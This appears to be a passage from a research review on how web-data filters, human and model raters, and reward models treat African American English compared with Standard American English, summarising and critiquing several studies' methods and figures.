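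Average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, though each association was modest. A one-point rise in the average score was associated with a doubling of local home values or a 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with degrees. The combined difference can be larger. According to the study's coefficients, a school of 2,000 students in a fully urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees would score about 13 points higher than a school of 250 students in an 80% rural county where homes cost $100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

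The filter also responded to style. Other things being equal, opinion articles with first- or second-person pronouns scored 5 points lower, and articles twice as long scored 9 points higher. Topic mattered much more. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. The main comparison of schools did not control for topic, so part of the association with wealth may reflect what students in richer areas write about.

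Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on professional news and found no significant difference between outlets that fact-checkers considered reliable and those they considered unreliable. Factual reliability is the closest thing to a moral quality in the study.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. All five filters that compare pages with reference text were slightly harsher on people in less prestigious occupations. The study's version of the GPT-3 filter gave many of its lowest scores to pages by home inspectors and estate agents, and many of its highest to pages by news correspondents and game developers. This looks like a preference for certain subjects at least as much as a class bias, and in the study's regressions many topics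 had stronger effects than the other factors.

Lucy and colleagues found that filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, which counts against the idea that filters simply reward polished prose. They had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. Nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the topic was the same. For example, one set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

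### How little AAE the corpora contain

The makers of the web corpus C4 used a crude filter, a list of banned words, to remove offensive pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it identified as English associated with white Americans. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene words, and it includes a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed.

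In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues applied the same classifier to 12 corpora. The table shows some of their results. For C4, it uses the version that was not filtered with the banned-word list.

| Corpus | Documents in AAE (%) |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18 |
| C4 without the banned-word list | 0.11 |
| C4 | 0.07 |
| FineWeb | 0.03 |
| RedPajama | 0.007 |
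| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009 |

The share in FineWeb-Edu is about one thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. A collection of educational pages would contain little casual writing in any dialect, so register probably explains part of that drop.

The classifier is unreliable on web pages because it was trained on tweets. Three AAE speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents it had labelled AAE. They found recognisable AAE features in 44.7% of the documents with a predicted probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9, where a good classifier would be more accurate. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier may also miss AAE that doesn't resemble tweets, so the true share of AAE in C4 is uncertain, but it is plainly small.

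Much of the AAE that remains is unlike ordinary speech. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have a human author, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents labelled AAE in C4 shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on such text could learn to associate the dialect with the subjects it appears alongside, much as human listeners do through indexicality. Counting documents can't show whether models have learned stereotypes in this way.

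Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters on web pages in both dialects, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE pages than SAE pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which is surprising if filters remove AAE because it is less like Wikipedia. The SAE pages were also about 50% longer than the AAE pages, which may explain part of the difference for filters that favour long documents, as the GPT-3 filter does.

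Toxicity filters come closest to a moral judgment, because developers use them to remove hateful or abusive text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four filters for hateful, toxic or sexual text, looking at whom a sentence mentions instead of who wrote it. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words caught 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences. That figure is probably too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers chose to include many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. But it suggests that these filters often flag text for its vocabulary when people see no harm in it.

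### How well models predict AAE

Models trained on little AAE should be worse at predicting it. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested this on nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using 1,200 reasoning problems, each in an SAE and an AAE version.

The test measured loss in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, averaged over the text. All nine models had a higher loss on AAE than on SAE, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats (about 0.56 on average). A gap of 0.56 means that the model typically gives the next token in the AAE version 57% of the probability it would have in the SAE version, for example about 23% instead of 40%.

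High loss means that the model assigned the text a low probability, which is different from judging its writer to be stupid or dishonest. The loss could be high simply because African American English (AAE) is scarce in the training data. The gap in loss between AAE and Standard English may also be larger for problems in mathematics, logic and programming than for everyday text, because these problems call for the formal register of AAE, which is rarer.

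Elle also compared gradients. A gradient is the set of small changes to a model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its loss on a given text. The similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Two versions of the same problem should change a model in similar ways. Elle took the unrelated texts from the same set of problems.

| Text compared with an SAE problem | Average similarity of gradients |
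|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with random characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Changing the dialect therefore altered the gradient more than changing the problem did, and about as much as deleting every seventh character. Elle takes this to mean that models find AAE harder to learn from than unrelated SAE text, but the measurement shows only that the two dialects push the parameters in different directions. Capital letters had an even larger effect, so gradients seem to depend heavily on surface form. But AAE lowered the accuracy of the models' answers by 3.09 percentage points, while corrupted and translated versions lowered it by only 0.04 to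 1.23.

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may contribute to the accuracy gap between dialects. It may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three pieces, and in a set of paired tweets AAE needed 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE. To test the tokenizer's role, Elle gave instruction-tuned versions of the models the same problems one character at a time, so that both dialects were split in the same way. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change.

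In another of Elle's comparisons, which used computer-generated versions of several dialects, Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than SAE but were even less predictable to models than AAE. Together, these results rule out the tokenizer as the sole cause of the gap. It could still have had an effect during training, because the models tested one character at a time had learned from text tokenized in the usual way.

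The loss gap is present in base models, so preference training isn't needed to produce it. But Elle trained no models, so the study can't show when the gap arises or what causes it. Finding out would require training otherwise identical models on corpora with different amounts of AAE, or with different filters.

### What can survive preference training

Christian and colleagues found that preference training is slow to override what a model picked up from the web. They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, with prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the models ranked words for agency, such as "success" and "ability", and words for communion, such as "love" and "friendship". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The differences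 were nearly medium in size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave to these words.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families, using identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 preference comparisons. More data narrowed the gap, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a run with 77,000, the gap shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, although their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

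Agency and communion are closely related to competence and warmth, but Christian and colleagues measured which words a model rewards as answers, not what it infers about a writer, and they did not test dialect. Their experiments show one way an association from pretraining can survive preference training, and an association between AAE and bad character could in principle survive the same way. It might even last longer, because preference data probably contain many answers about love and success but very few in AAE, so there would be little to correct it.

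Later training can also change how a model describes writers. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models tend to call users warm and competent, which models without such tuning do not necessarily do. The reward models that Elle tested also had dialect preferences that varied with the task, which simple inheritance from pretraining would not easily explain.

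## What human raters and preference data add

Preference labels could weaken or strengthen the associations a model learned in pretraining. The effect depends largely on who the raters are and whether they were told to ignore how an answer sounds.

### Who does the choosing

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes its raters in unusual detail. The company hired about 40 contractors. Ten of the 19 who answered a survey described themselves as Southeast Asian, six as white and two as Black or of African descent. About one in six was American, and 17 had a degree. Probably very few of them grew up hearing AAE.

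People who don't speak AAE are also overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many researchers find annotators, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). Outsiders can't check whether the same is true of most preference datasets because, as Mire and colleagues point out, developers publish little about their raters. The exception they name is PRISM, a 2024 dataset that records the backgrounds of 1,500 participants from 75 countries. But efforts like this have aimed for geographical variety, and a pool of raters from 75 countries can still include almost nobody who speaks AAE.

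Preference labels often come from language models rather than people. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, analysed four open preference datasets. GPT-4 judged the 61,000 pairs of answers in one and GPT-4o the 270,000 in another, while people judged about 29,000 pairs in the other two. Language models therefore produced more than nine in ten of these labels. Both models had themselves been through preference training, so a new model trained on their labels can indirectly learn the preferences of earlier human raters.

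### What the instructions ask for

OpenAI asked its contractors for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and listed clear language among the signs of helpfulness. In borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They also flagged answers that would be inappropriate for such an assistant to give. These instructions weren't about dialect, but customer assistants usually speak in a polite, fairly standard register. A rater who pictures one may find an answer in casual AAE out of place, however good its advice. For its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

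Some annotation instructions tie quality to schooling. In *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators scored creative writing from 0 to 3. The rubric compares a 3 to professionally published work, a 2 to a standard university essay, a 1 to a middle-school essay, and a 0 to elementary-school or illiterate writing. Its criteria include whether the language is "grammatically correct". An annotator who took that to mean SAE grammar would mark down a story narrated in AAE. But the rubric also penalises needlessly technical words, and its criteria cover humour that depends on slang and whether the style suits the genre and audience, so it doesn't simply favour formality.

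The label used in training usually records only which answer the rater preferred, whatever the instructions were. Suppose a tenant asks about an eviction notice. One answer is casual and gives the correct deadline, and the other is formal and vague about it. A rater who picks the formal answer may have trusted it more, found it more respectful, or failed to notice the missing deadline, and the label is the same in each case. Some datasets include separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. That helps only if raters judge each quality separately, and a rater who likes an answer's tone may well rate it higher on every quality.

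### Dialect heard as offence

The clearest evidence that raters treat dialect as a moral fault comes from the labelling used to train moderation systems. Researchers ask annotators whether a post is offensive, hateful or abusive, which is a judgment of the writer's conduct rather than education.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of AAE correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or if its author identified as African American. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate from the same work of up to 46% for AAE, meaning the model flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had considered harmless. A model can use dialect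 as a proxy for offensiveness without any annotator intending it.

The correlation could be an artifact of sampling. Researchers often collect tweets by searching for insults, so the AAE tweets in a dataset may contain more of them. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and then compared tweets that contained the same keyword. The gap tended to persist, though not for every word. One classifier was 2.7 times as likely to predict hate speech for tweets resembling Black users' language when the tweets contained a common insult for women, but slightly less likely when they contained a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. Tweets that share a keyword can still differ in meaning, so this test is weaker than one with matched pairs. Even a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged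 tweets resembling Black users' language as sexist at almost twice the rate of tweets resembling white users' language.

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told some annotators the likely dialect of each AAE tweet and prompted others to consider the likely race of its author. Annotators who knew the dialect were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive than those who had only the text. Since the tweets were the same, the difference must come from how people read them.

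There are at least two explanations. Annotators may have realised that a phrase which sounded aggressive to them was ordinary among the people who used it. Or they may have become careful not to look racist once someone had raised the subject, and stopped expressing a bias they still held. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations or show which labels were right. Some of the tweets may have been insulting, and the informed annotators may have been too lenient.

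*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, reports two US studies of which annotators perceive AAE as toxic. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five in AAE, five anti-Black and five merely vulgar. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

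People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. More conservative annotators showed the same pattern. In the first study, the correlation between racist beliefs and the offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts was −0.51, which is large for research of this kind. Differences in general sensitivity can't explain why ratings of the two kinds of post moved in opposite directions, because a more easily offended annotator would rate both higher.

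The evidence on dialect itself is less clear. The AAE posts are full of casual spellings such as "u" and "ppl", and the study has no SAE versions of them, so some annotators may have disliked the register. Participants also rated how offensive or racist each post was, not how honest or kind its writer seemed. Still, the ratings show that some people see wrongdoing in harmless AAE, which research on intelligence and education can't show. One such post advises readers to drop people who don't benefit them and save the space for somebody who will.

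The same article tested Perspective API, a popular system for rating toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its ratings agreed more with annotators who scored high on racist beliefs than with those who scored low, so averaging many annotators' labels had not produced a neutral point of view.

We don't know how much of this applies to current moderation systems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, an overview from October 2026, supports its claims about dialect with studies from 2019 to 2022. It also cites a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated a significant number of American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, presumably because drag queens use insults playfully. The classifiers in these studies were much simpler than today's language models, which can use far more context, so the old error rates shouldn't be quoted as current. But datasets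 can outlive classifiers, and training or testing a new model on the old labels still means relying on those annotators' opinions.

### How little AAE raters see

Mire and colleagues suggest that annotators of preference data might perceive AAE the same way. But annotators can reject an answer in AAE only if they see one. To estimate how often they do, Mire and colleagues sampled up to 30,000 examples from each public dataset they could identify as used to train 13 reward models. They scored each text from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to AAE, using an existing classifier built from tweet locations and census data.

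| Text | Average AAE score |
|---|---|
| Preference data behind the 13 reward models | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Preferred answers in a benchmark written mostly in SAE | 0.06 |
| The same answers, changed into AAE by rule | 0.10 |
| SAE versions of AAE texts written by people | 0.19 |
| The original AAE texts | 0.39 |

These are average scores, so 0.06 doesn't mean that 6% of the texts are in AAE. The benchmark answers contain hardly any AAE and still score 0.06, and the preference data score about the same. The fourth row shows that the classifier also picks up something other than dialect. Most of the texts in that row are tweets that people had rewritten in SAE, yet they score three times as high as the benchmark answers, probably because of their subjects or casual register. The low scores for preference data may therefore partly reflect the formal prose of chatbots, and the classifier might miss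 formal AAE. Even so, it would be surprising if the datasets contained much AAE of any kind.

A reward model that scores AAE low has therefore more likely kept the association from pretraining, or extended to AAE what it learned from other features, such as misspellings and slang. Raters could contribute to the second route without ever seeing the dialect, by voting down answers with those features. They are unlikely to have taught the model the association directly, by seeing many answers in AAE and voting them down.

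### How strongly style pulls

Style varies much more than dialect in preference data, so researchers can measure its effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed altered pairs of responses to people and reward models. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of cases, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Both groups therefore chose the plain version more often than not, but the reward models did so only slightly.

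Averaged over all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon, but only about 15% of the time on lists. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. Annotators had also favored lists in the training data, picking the answer with a list in 65.5% of the comparisons where only one answer had one.

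Some of the human majorities reflect little agreement. Each came from the votes of three people, recruited online in the United States and Britain, except that the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves. The published agreement rates imply that voting was unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs, roughly what random voting would produce. It was unanimous on about a third of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. A model that departs from the majority on length may therefore be departing from a very weak consensus. The vagueness result is harder to dismiss, although it reflects the taste of three researchers.

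Raters can also reward a turn of phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that both raters of preference data and open reward models favour answers containing "rather than", a phrase about seven times as frequent in recent papers on language technology as it was in 2019. Asking a model to be honest also made it use the phrase more. Such instructions were assigned at random in one dataset, so the instruction itself caused the increase. A judge who rewards answers for sounding honest may therefore be partly rewarding the phrase.

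A preference in the data doesn't always show up in the model's writing, though. The same study followed one open model, Tülu 3 8B, through its training stages and found no sign that preference training made it use "rather than" more often. The models that used the phrase heavily were recent commercial ones, whose preference data are not public.

### Whether polish is part of quality

Raters may, however, be right to reward polish. A clear layout helps people find what they need, and a precise vocabulary can help writers say more in fewer words. If so, a reward model that scores these features is partly measuring quality, and correcting for them would make the model worse.

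Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) explain in *What Wins a Vote?* that votes by ordinary users can't settle the matter. They analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and choose the better answer. Their model accounted for which chatbot wrote each answer and for 13 features of style. Of these features, varied vocabulary and bold text had the most stable associations with winning. An increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into about 54 to 46. For bold text the increase was 11.0%, or about 53 to 47. Measures of readability and sentence length, which are closer to what most people mean by formality, added little.

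Varied vocabulary may have impressed voters, or it may have come with more specific information. The data can't separate these explanations and contain nothing about who the voters were. One comparison suggests that voters rely on visible cues when they have little other information. The advantage of bold text was 15.8% when people voted after a single question and 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation, while the advantage of varied vocabulary barely changed. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

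Zilinskas and colleagues also tried an indirect test. If formatting merely misled voters, removing its influence should bring the ranking of chatbots closer to independent tests of ability. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven tests, although none of the differences was statistically clear. This is weak evidence for the reply, since better chatbots may also format more. Randomly adding or removing formatting in otherwise identical answers would show whether it changes votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to that design. They found that people mostly rejected jargon when it was the main change, which counts against treating all polish as quality. Testing whether those people were right would require another measure, such as how well readers understand or use each version.

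The reply is also much weaker for dialect than for layout. A list can make an answer easier for almost anyone to follow, but replacing African American English grammar with Standard American English grammar makes it easier for readers who know the standard variety better. Replacing habitual "be" can also remove part of the meaning.

Ying and colleagues tested what reward models could still recognise after objective differences between texts were removed. They collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, screened out those with serious errors, and kept pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. Four standard reward models, which output a single score, picked that text 52.7% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that such models have mainly learned to detect errors.

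That is plausible, but the figures need some care. The texts were supposed to be similar in length, yet the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, so favouring longer texts would have raised a model's score somewhat. Two of the four models have almost identical results in every English genre, which looks like a copying mistake, though leaving out one set would barely change the average. One model reached 62.6% in English, well above chance. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging did better, averaging about 65%. The article's highlighted 81.8% is their best single result.

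If reward models mainly detect errors, the danger for AAE comes from false positives rather than from raters' taste in prose. A model trained almost entirely on SAE could easily misclassify a regular feature of AAE, such as the missing "is" in "he working", as an error.

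## What reward models do with dialect

Two studies have tested whether reward models penalise AAE, and the results depend heavily on who wrote the AAE. In 2025, Mire and colleagues tested 17 models on a standard benchmark, and all of them scored SAE higher on average. In 2026, Elle tested ten models with AAE written by people and found small preferences in both directions.

### Turning a benchmark into AAE

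Mire and colleagues started from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. People judged some of the answers. For the rest, the benchmark's makers paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weaker model and assumed the strong model's answer was better. Mire and colleagues removed items containing program code, because translating a keyword would break the program, and were left with 1,843 items.

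They rewrote every prompt and answer in two rule-based passes. The first applied ten grammar rules from a tool called VALUE, which dropped "is", for example, or turned "cannot provide information" into "cannot provide no information". The second applied ten spelling rules from another tool, PhonATe, to imitate pronunciation, so "the" often became "deh" and "with" became "wiff".

AAE speakers had checked both tools. Three of them judged the grammar rules and found each one at least 91.4% accurate. But they judged one change at a time, and a long answer contains many. If each change were 91.4% accurate and errors were independent, a passage with ten changes would be error-free only about 41% of the time. Linguistics students who spoke AAE rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

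### Accuracy, scores and mirroring

A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. On the SAE items, the 17 models were right 70% to 89% of the time. All of them did worse on the AAE versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average drop was 4 points, or about 74 more mistakes per model.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two versions directly. Every model scored the SAE answers higher on average, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03 and a mean of 0.68. If these figures use the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, as is common for paired tests, a d of 0.68 means the SAE version scores higher in about three pairs out of four.

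The third test measured whether models reward an answer for matching the user's dialect. For each prompt, Mire and colleagues compared an SAE answer with an AAE one. The SAE answer scored higher in every model, by an average of 0.62 when the prompt was in SAE and 0.57 when it was in AAE, so the user's dialect made almost no difference.

Of the three results, this one has the clearest consequence for training. A developer who tunes a chatbot on such scores pushes it towards SAE whichever dialect the user writes in, though some AAE speakers may prefer SAE replies. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar tendency in six open chat models, which tended to favour SAE continuations even after an AAE opening. Given "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

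### The phone PIN and the sick dog

Mire and colleagues illustrate the accuracy drop with items where a model's preferred answer changed with the dialect. In one, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The better answer refuses for privacy reasons, and the worse one is "1234". The reward model Matter scored the refusal higher in SAE, but scored "1234" higher in the AAE version ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"). Mire and colleagues describe this as leaking private information, although a reward model only scores answers and does not write them.

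The rules left "1234" unchanged but altered the refusal, which now included the wording "only be known to deh owner of deh device". It also included "it a sensitive piece of information", although AAE speakers very rarely drop the "s" from "it's". The model was therefore comparing two answers of which only the good one had been damaged. A model that deducted a little for every odd spelling could make the same switch without treating privacy any differently. Matter's overall accuracy fell by only one point, which was not significant, so the example isn't typical even of that model.

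The sick-dog example has the same problem. The user asks, "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", which the rules left unchanged. The better answer declines to say where, but it is sympathetic and warns that euthanasia without a vet is illegal in most places. The worse answer is "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The model OffsetBias preferred the sympathetic refusal in SAE. It preferred the curt one in AAE, where the sympathetic refusal contained "infermation" and "ufenize" and the curt one was unchanged. Since both answers refuse, a user given the curt one would lose only some kindness and a useful warning.

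In one arithmetic item, the rules deleted "is" from between two numbers, so the correct answer to 45 divided by 9 became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". A small model preferred the wrong answer, 22.5, but human readers might also have trouble with the altered sentence.

One-sided damage doesn't explain the worst of the four examples, in which a user asked how to kill a person. The rules garbled both the refusal and a set of instructions, and a model that had preferred the refusal in SAE preferred the instructions in AAE. But almost any rewriting of 1,843 items would change some choices, so a few examples don't show that dialect is the cause. It would help to compare accuracy on items where the rules made about the same number of changes to both answers.

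### Tweets written by people

Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. In 2,019 of the pairs, crowdworkers had rewritten AAE tweets in SAE. In the other 346, AAE speakers had written SAE counterparts to AAE texts from the internet and transcribed speech. None of the texts were replies to a prompt, so the researchers gave the reward models an empty one.

The consistent preference for SAE disappeared. Nine models scored the AAE versions significantly higher, six scored the SAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The average effect was −0.07, where a negative number means a preference for AAE. The table shows seven of the models.

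| Model | Change in accuracy in AAE (points) | Preference for SAE, rule-made AAE (d) | Preference for SAE, human-written AAE (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | −2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Eurus 7B | −4 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| GRM Llama 3 8B | −4 | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| InternLM2 20B | −4 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | −6 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

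Qwen1.5 had the weakest preference for SAE on the benchmark and the strongest on the human-written texts. Across all 17 models, the two sets of effect sizes correlate at only about 0.2. If both tests measured one stable preference between SAE and AAE, the correlation should be much higher.

The lean towards AAE comes mostly from one kind of model. Five of the 17 are chat models trained by direct preference optimization rather than separate reward models. Four of these five favoured AAE, three of them more strongly than any other model in the study. The twelve ordinary reward models split evenly, with five favouring each dialect and two favouring neither. It is safer to conclude that the models showed no general preference on the human-written texts than that reward models favour AAE.

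Mire and colleagues also correlated each text's score with a classifier's estimate of how much the text resembled AAE. A negative correlation means that texts more like AAE tended to score lower. (The article's main text states the opposite, but the table's caption is correct.) Among the human-written texts, nine correlations were negative and eight positive, ranging from −0.32 to 0.38. Among the benchmark texts, eleven were significantly negative and five positive. This is weaker evidence than the paired comparison, because texts that differ in dialect may also differ in subject.

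### The dispute over machine-made AAE

Mire and colleagues attribute the mixed result partly to the tweets, which have no prompts and so are unlike anything a reward model normally scores. They therefore put more weight on the benchmark. Their concern is fair, but the AAE in the benchmark doesn't resemble what people normally write.

Another flaw in the tweets is that the SAE versions differ from the AAE originals in formality as well as dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) note in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that the crowdworkers were instructed to spell out "lol", correct the punctuation and remove emoticons. They were also supposed to keep nearly all swear words, but in over 10% of cases the AAE tweet contained more of them than its rewrite. Any reward model that scores formal, clean language higher should therefore favour the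 SAE tweets, which makes it more surprising that so many models didn't.

Some of the rewrites are also stilted. In one, "swerve" became "I would request you that you stop". The benchmark pairs SAE originals with AAE rewrites, while the tweets are AAE originals paired with SAE rewrites. A model that scored originals above clumsy rewrites would therefore produce both results, preferring SAE in the benchmark and leaning towards AAE in the tweets, even if dialect had no effect on its scores.

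*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* takes nearly the opposite view of synthetic AAE, arguing from earlier work that it understates the effect of real dialect. Its own test used a language model to translate more than 17,000 AAE tweets into SAE. Chat models still favoured the SAE continuations, even though the SAE was now the rewrite. This is evidence that chat models, at least, don't simply prefer original text to rewrites. But a language model's SAE is probably smoother than a crowdworker's, and easier for other language models to predict.

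Both sides of the dispute could be right. Rules cover only a few features of a dialect, and a classifier trained on tweets still rated the rule-made answers as far more like white Americans' English (0.59) than like AAE (0.10). Tests that use such answers may therefore understate how often a model misunderstands real speakers. But the rules also introduce errors that no speaker would make, and those errors can exaggerate the drop in score.

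### Changing only the question

Elle's test uses the same 1,200 reasoning problems as Elle's loss measurements. They come from the ReDial benchmark, for which AAE speakers rewrote SAE originals, so the AAE text was not generated by rules. Elle gave each reward model each problem in both SAE and AAE, with the same correct answer after both versions. Mire and colleagues had changed the dialect of the answer as well.

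Models scored the correct answer higher after an SAE question than after an AAE question when the problem was about algorithms (by 0.43 points on average), but lower when it was about logic (by 0.08) or planning (by 0.14). The difference in mathematics was not significant. With all ten models pooled, no task had an effect size above 0.25.

Pooling hides some larger effects in opposite directions. Across all tasks, five models favoured SAE questions, three favoured AAE questions, and two showed no significant difference. Elle's test statistics imply a d of about 0.4 in favour of SAE for one model and about 0.3 in favour of AAE for another.

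Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 are both built on Llama 8B, but one starts from the base model and the other from a version already tuned to follow instructions. The one built on the base model scored answers to SAE questions 0.41 points higher than answers to AAE questions, while the other scored answers to AAE questions 0.19 points higher. Elle describes this as a reversal after instruction tuning. But the two reward models were trained separately, and with only one such pair, the difference could reflect some other detail of their training. It does suggest that the starting model can affect dialect preferences, as it affected preferences for words about love and success.

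These results are weak evidence of how a tuned chatbot would behave, since a bonus or penalty that depends only on the question cancels out in training. The difference may not be a penalty for the dialect itself either. Elle scored only correct answers, and a model that interprets an AAE question less accurately would also give the correct answer a lower score. Scoring a wrong answer too would help to distinguish these explanations. A penalty for the dialect should lower both scores, while poor interpretation should bring them closer together.

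Elle also scored isolated tokens by presenting each one as the answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Some tokens, such as "wanna" and "lil", occurred only in the AAE texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", occurred only in the SAE texts. The AAE-only tokens scored higher than the SAE-only tokens in nine of the ten models, with an average d of 0.24 across all ten.

This result shows that reward models do not penalise every word associated with AAE. It is weak evidence that they favour the dialect, because the tokens are not matched in meaning and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect. "Wanna" is also casual English for almost everyone, so register could explain some of the difference.

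### Four explanations for the penalty

The large penalty in the benchmark still needs an explanation. Reward models may have learned to penalize AAE itself, perhaps because of its associations in web text. If so, they should also give lower scores to real AAE tweets, but on the whole they don't. This explanation could still be correct if the penalty applies only to answers, or if the stilted SAE rewrites hid it.

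The models may instead be reacting to unnatural text. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways, none involving dialect. Mire and colleagues had also tested one of its models, InternLM2 20B, and found that AAE reduced its accuracy by 4 points. In *reWordBench*, changing, adding or deleting one character in 30% of the words reduced that model's accuracy by 6 to 10 points, and even paraphrasing the texts in SAE reduced it by 8. Wu and colleagues also found that alterations could shift the scores considerably while barely affecting accuracy.

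Rewriting alone can thus easily produce a fall of 4 points. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different parts of the benchmark and nobody matched their edits for severity. A typing error in every third word may well disrupt the text more than the AAE rules do.

A third possible explanation is that AAE is less familiar to the models. Language models predict AAE less well than SAE, and a reward model may give low scores to text to which its base model assigns low probability. But the tweets are a problem for this explanation too. In Elle's measurements, the AAE tweets typically had 2.9 times the perplexity of their SAE rewrites, so language models gave each token about a third of the probability. Yet the reward models showed no general preference for SAE on the human-written pairs, most of which are these tweets and their rewrites. The perplexity measurements come from other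 language models, but a difference that large would probably appear in the reward models' base models too.

Fein and colleagues provide more direct evidence that familiarity has a limited effect. For 4,800 chatbot answers, they estimated how typical each one was of ten different language models, then compared these estimates with the answers' scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4, and they included both positive and negative values. Reward models respond to particular chatbots' styles, but they don't consistently score familiar text higher.

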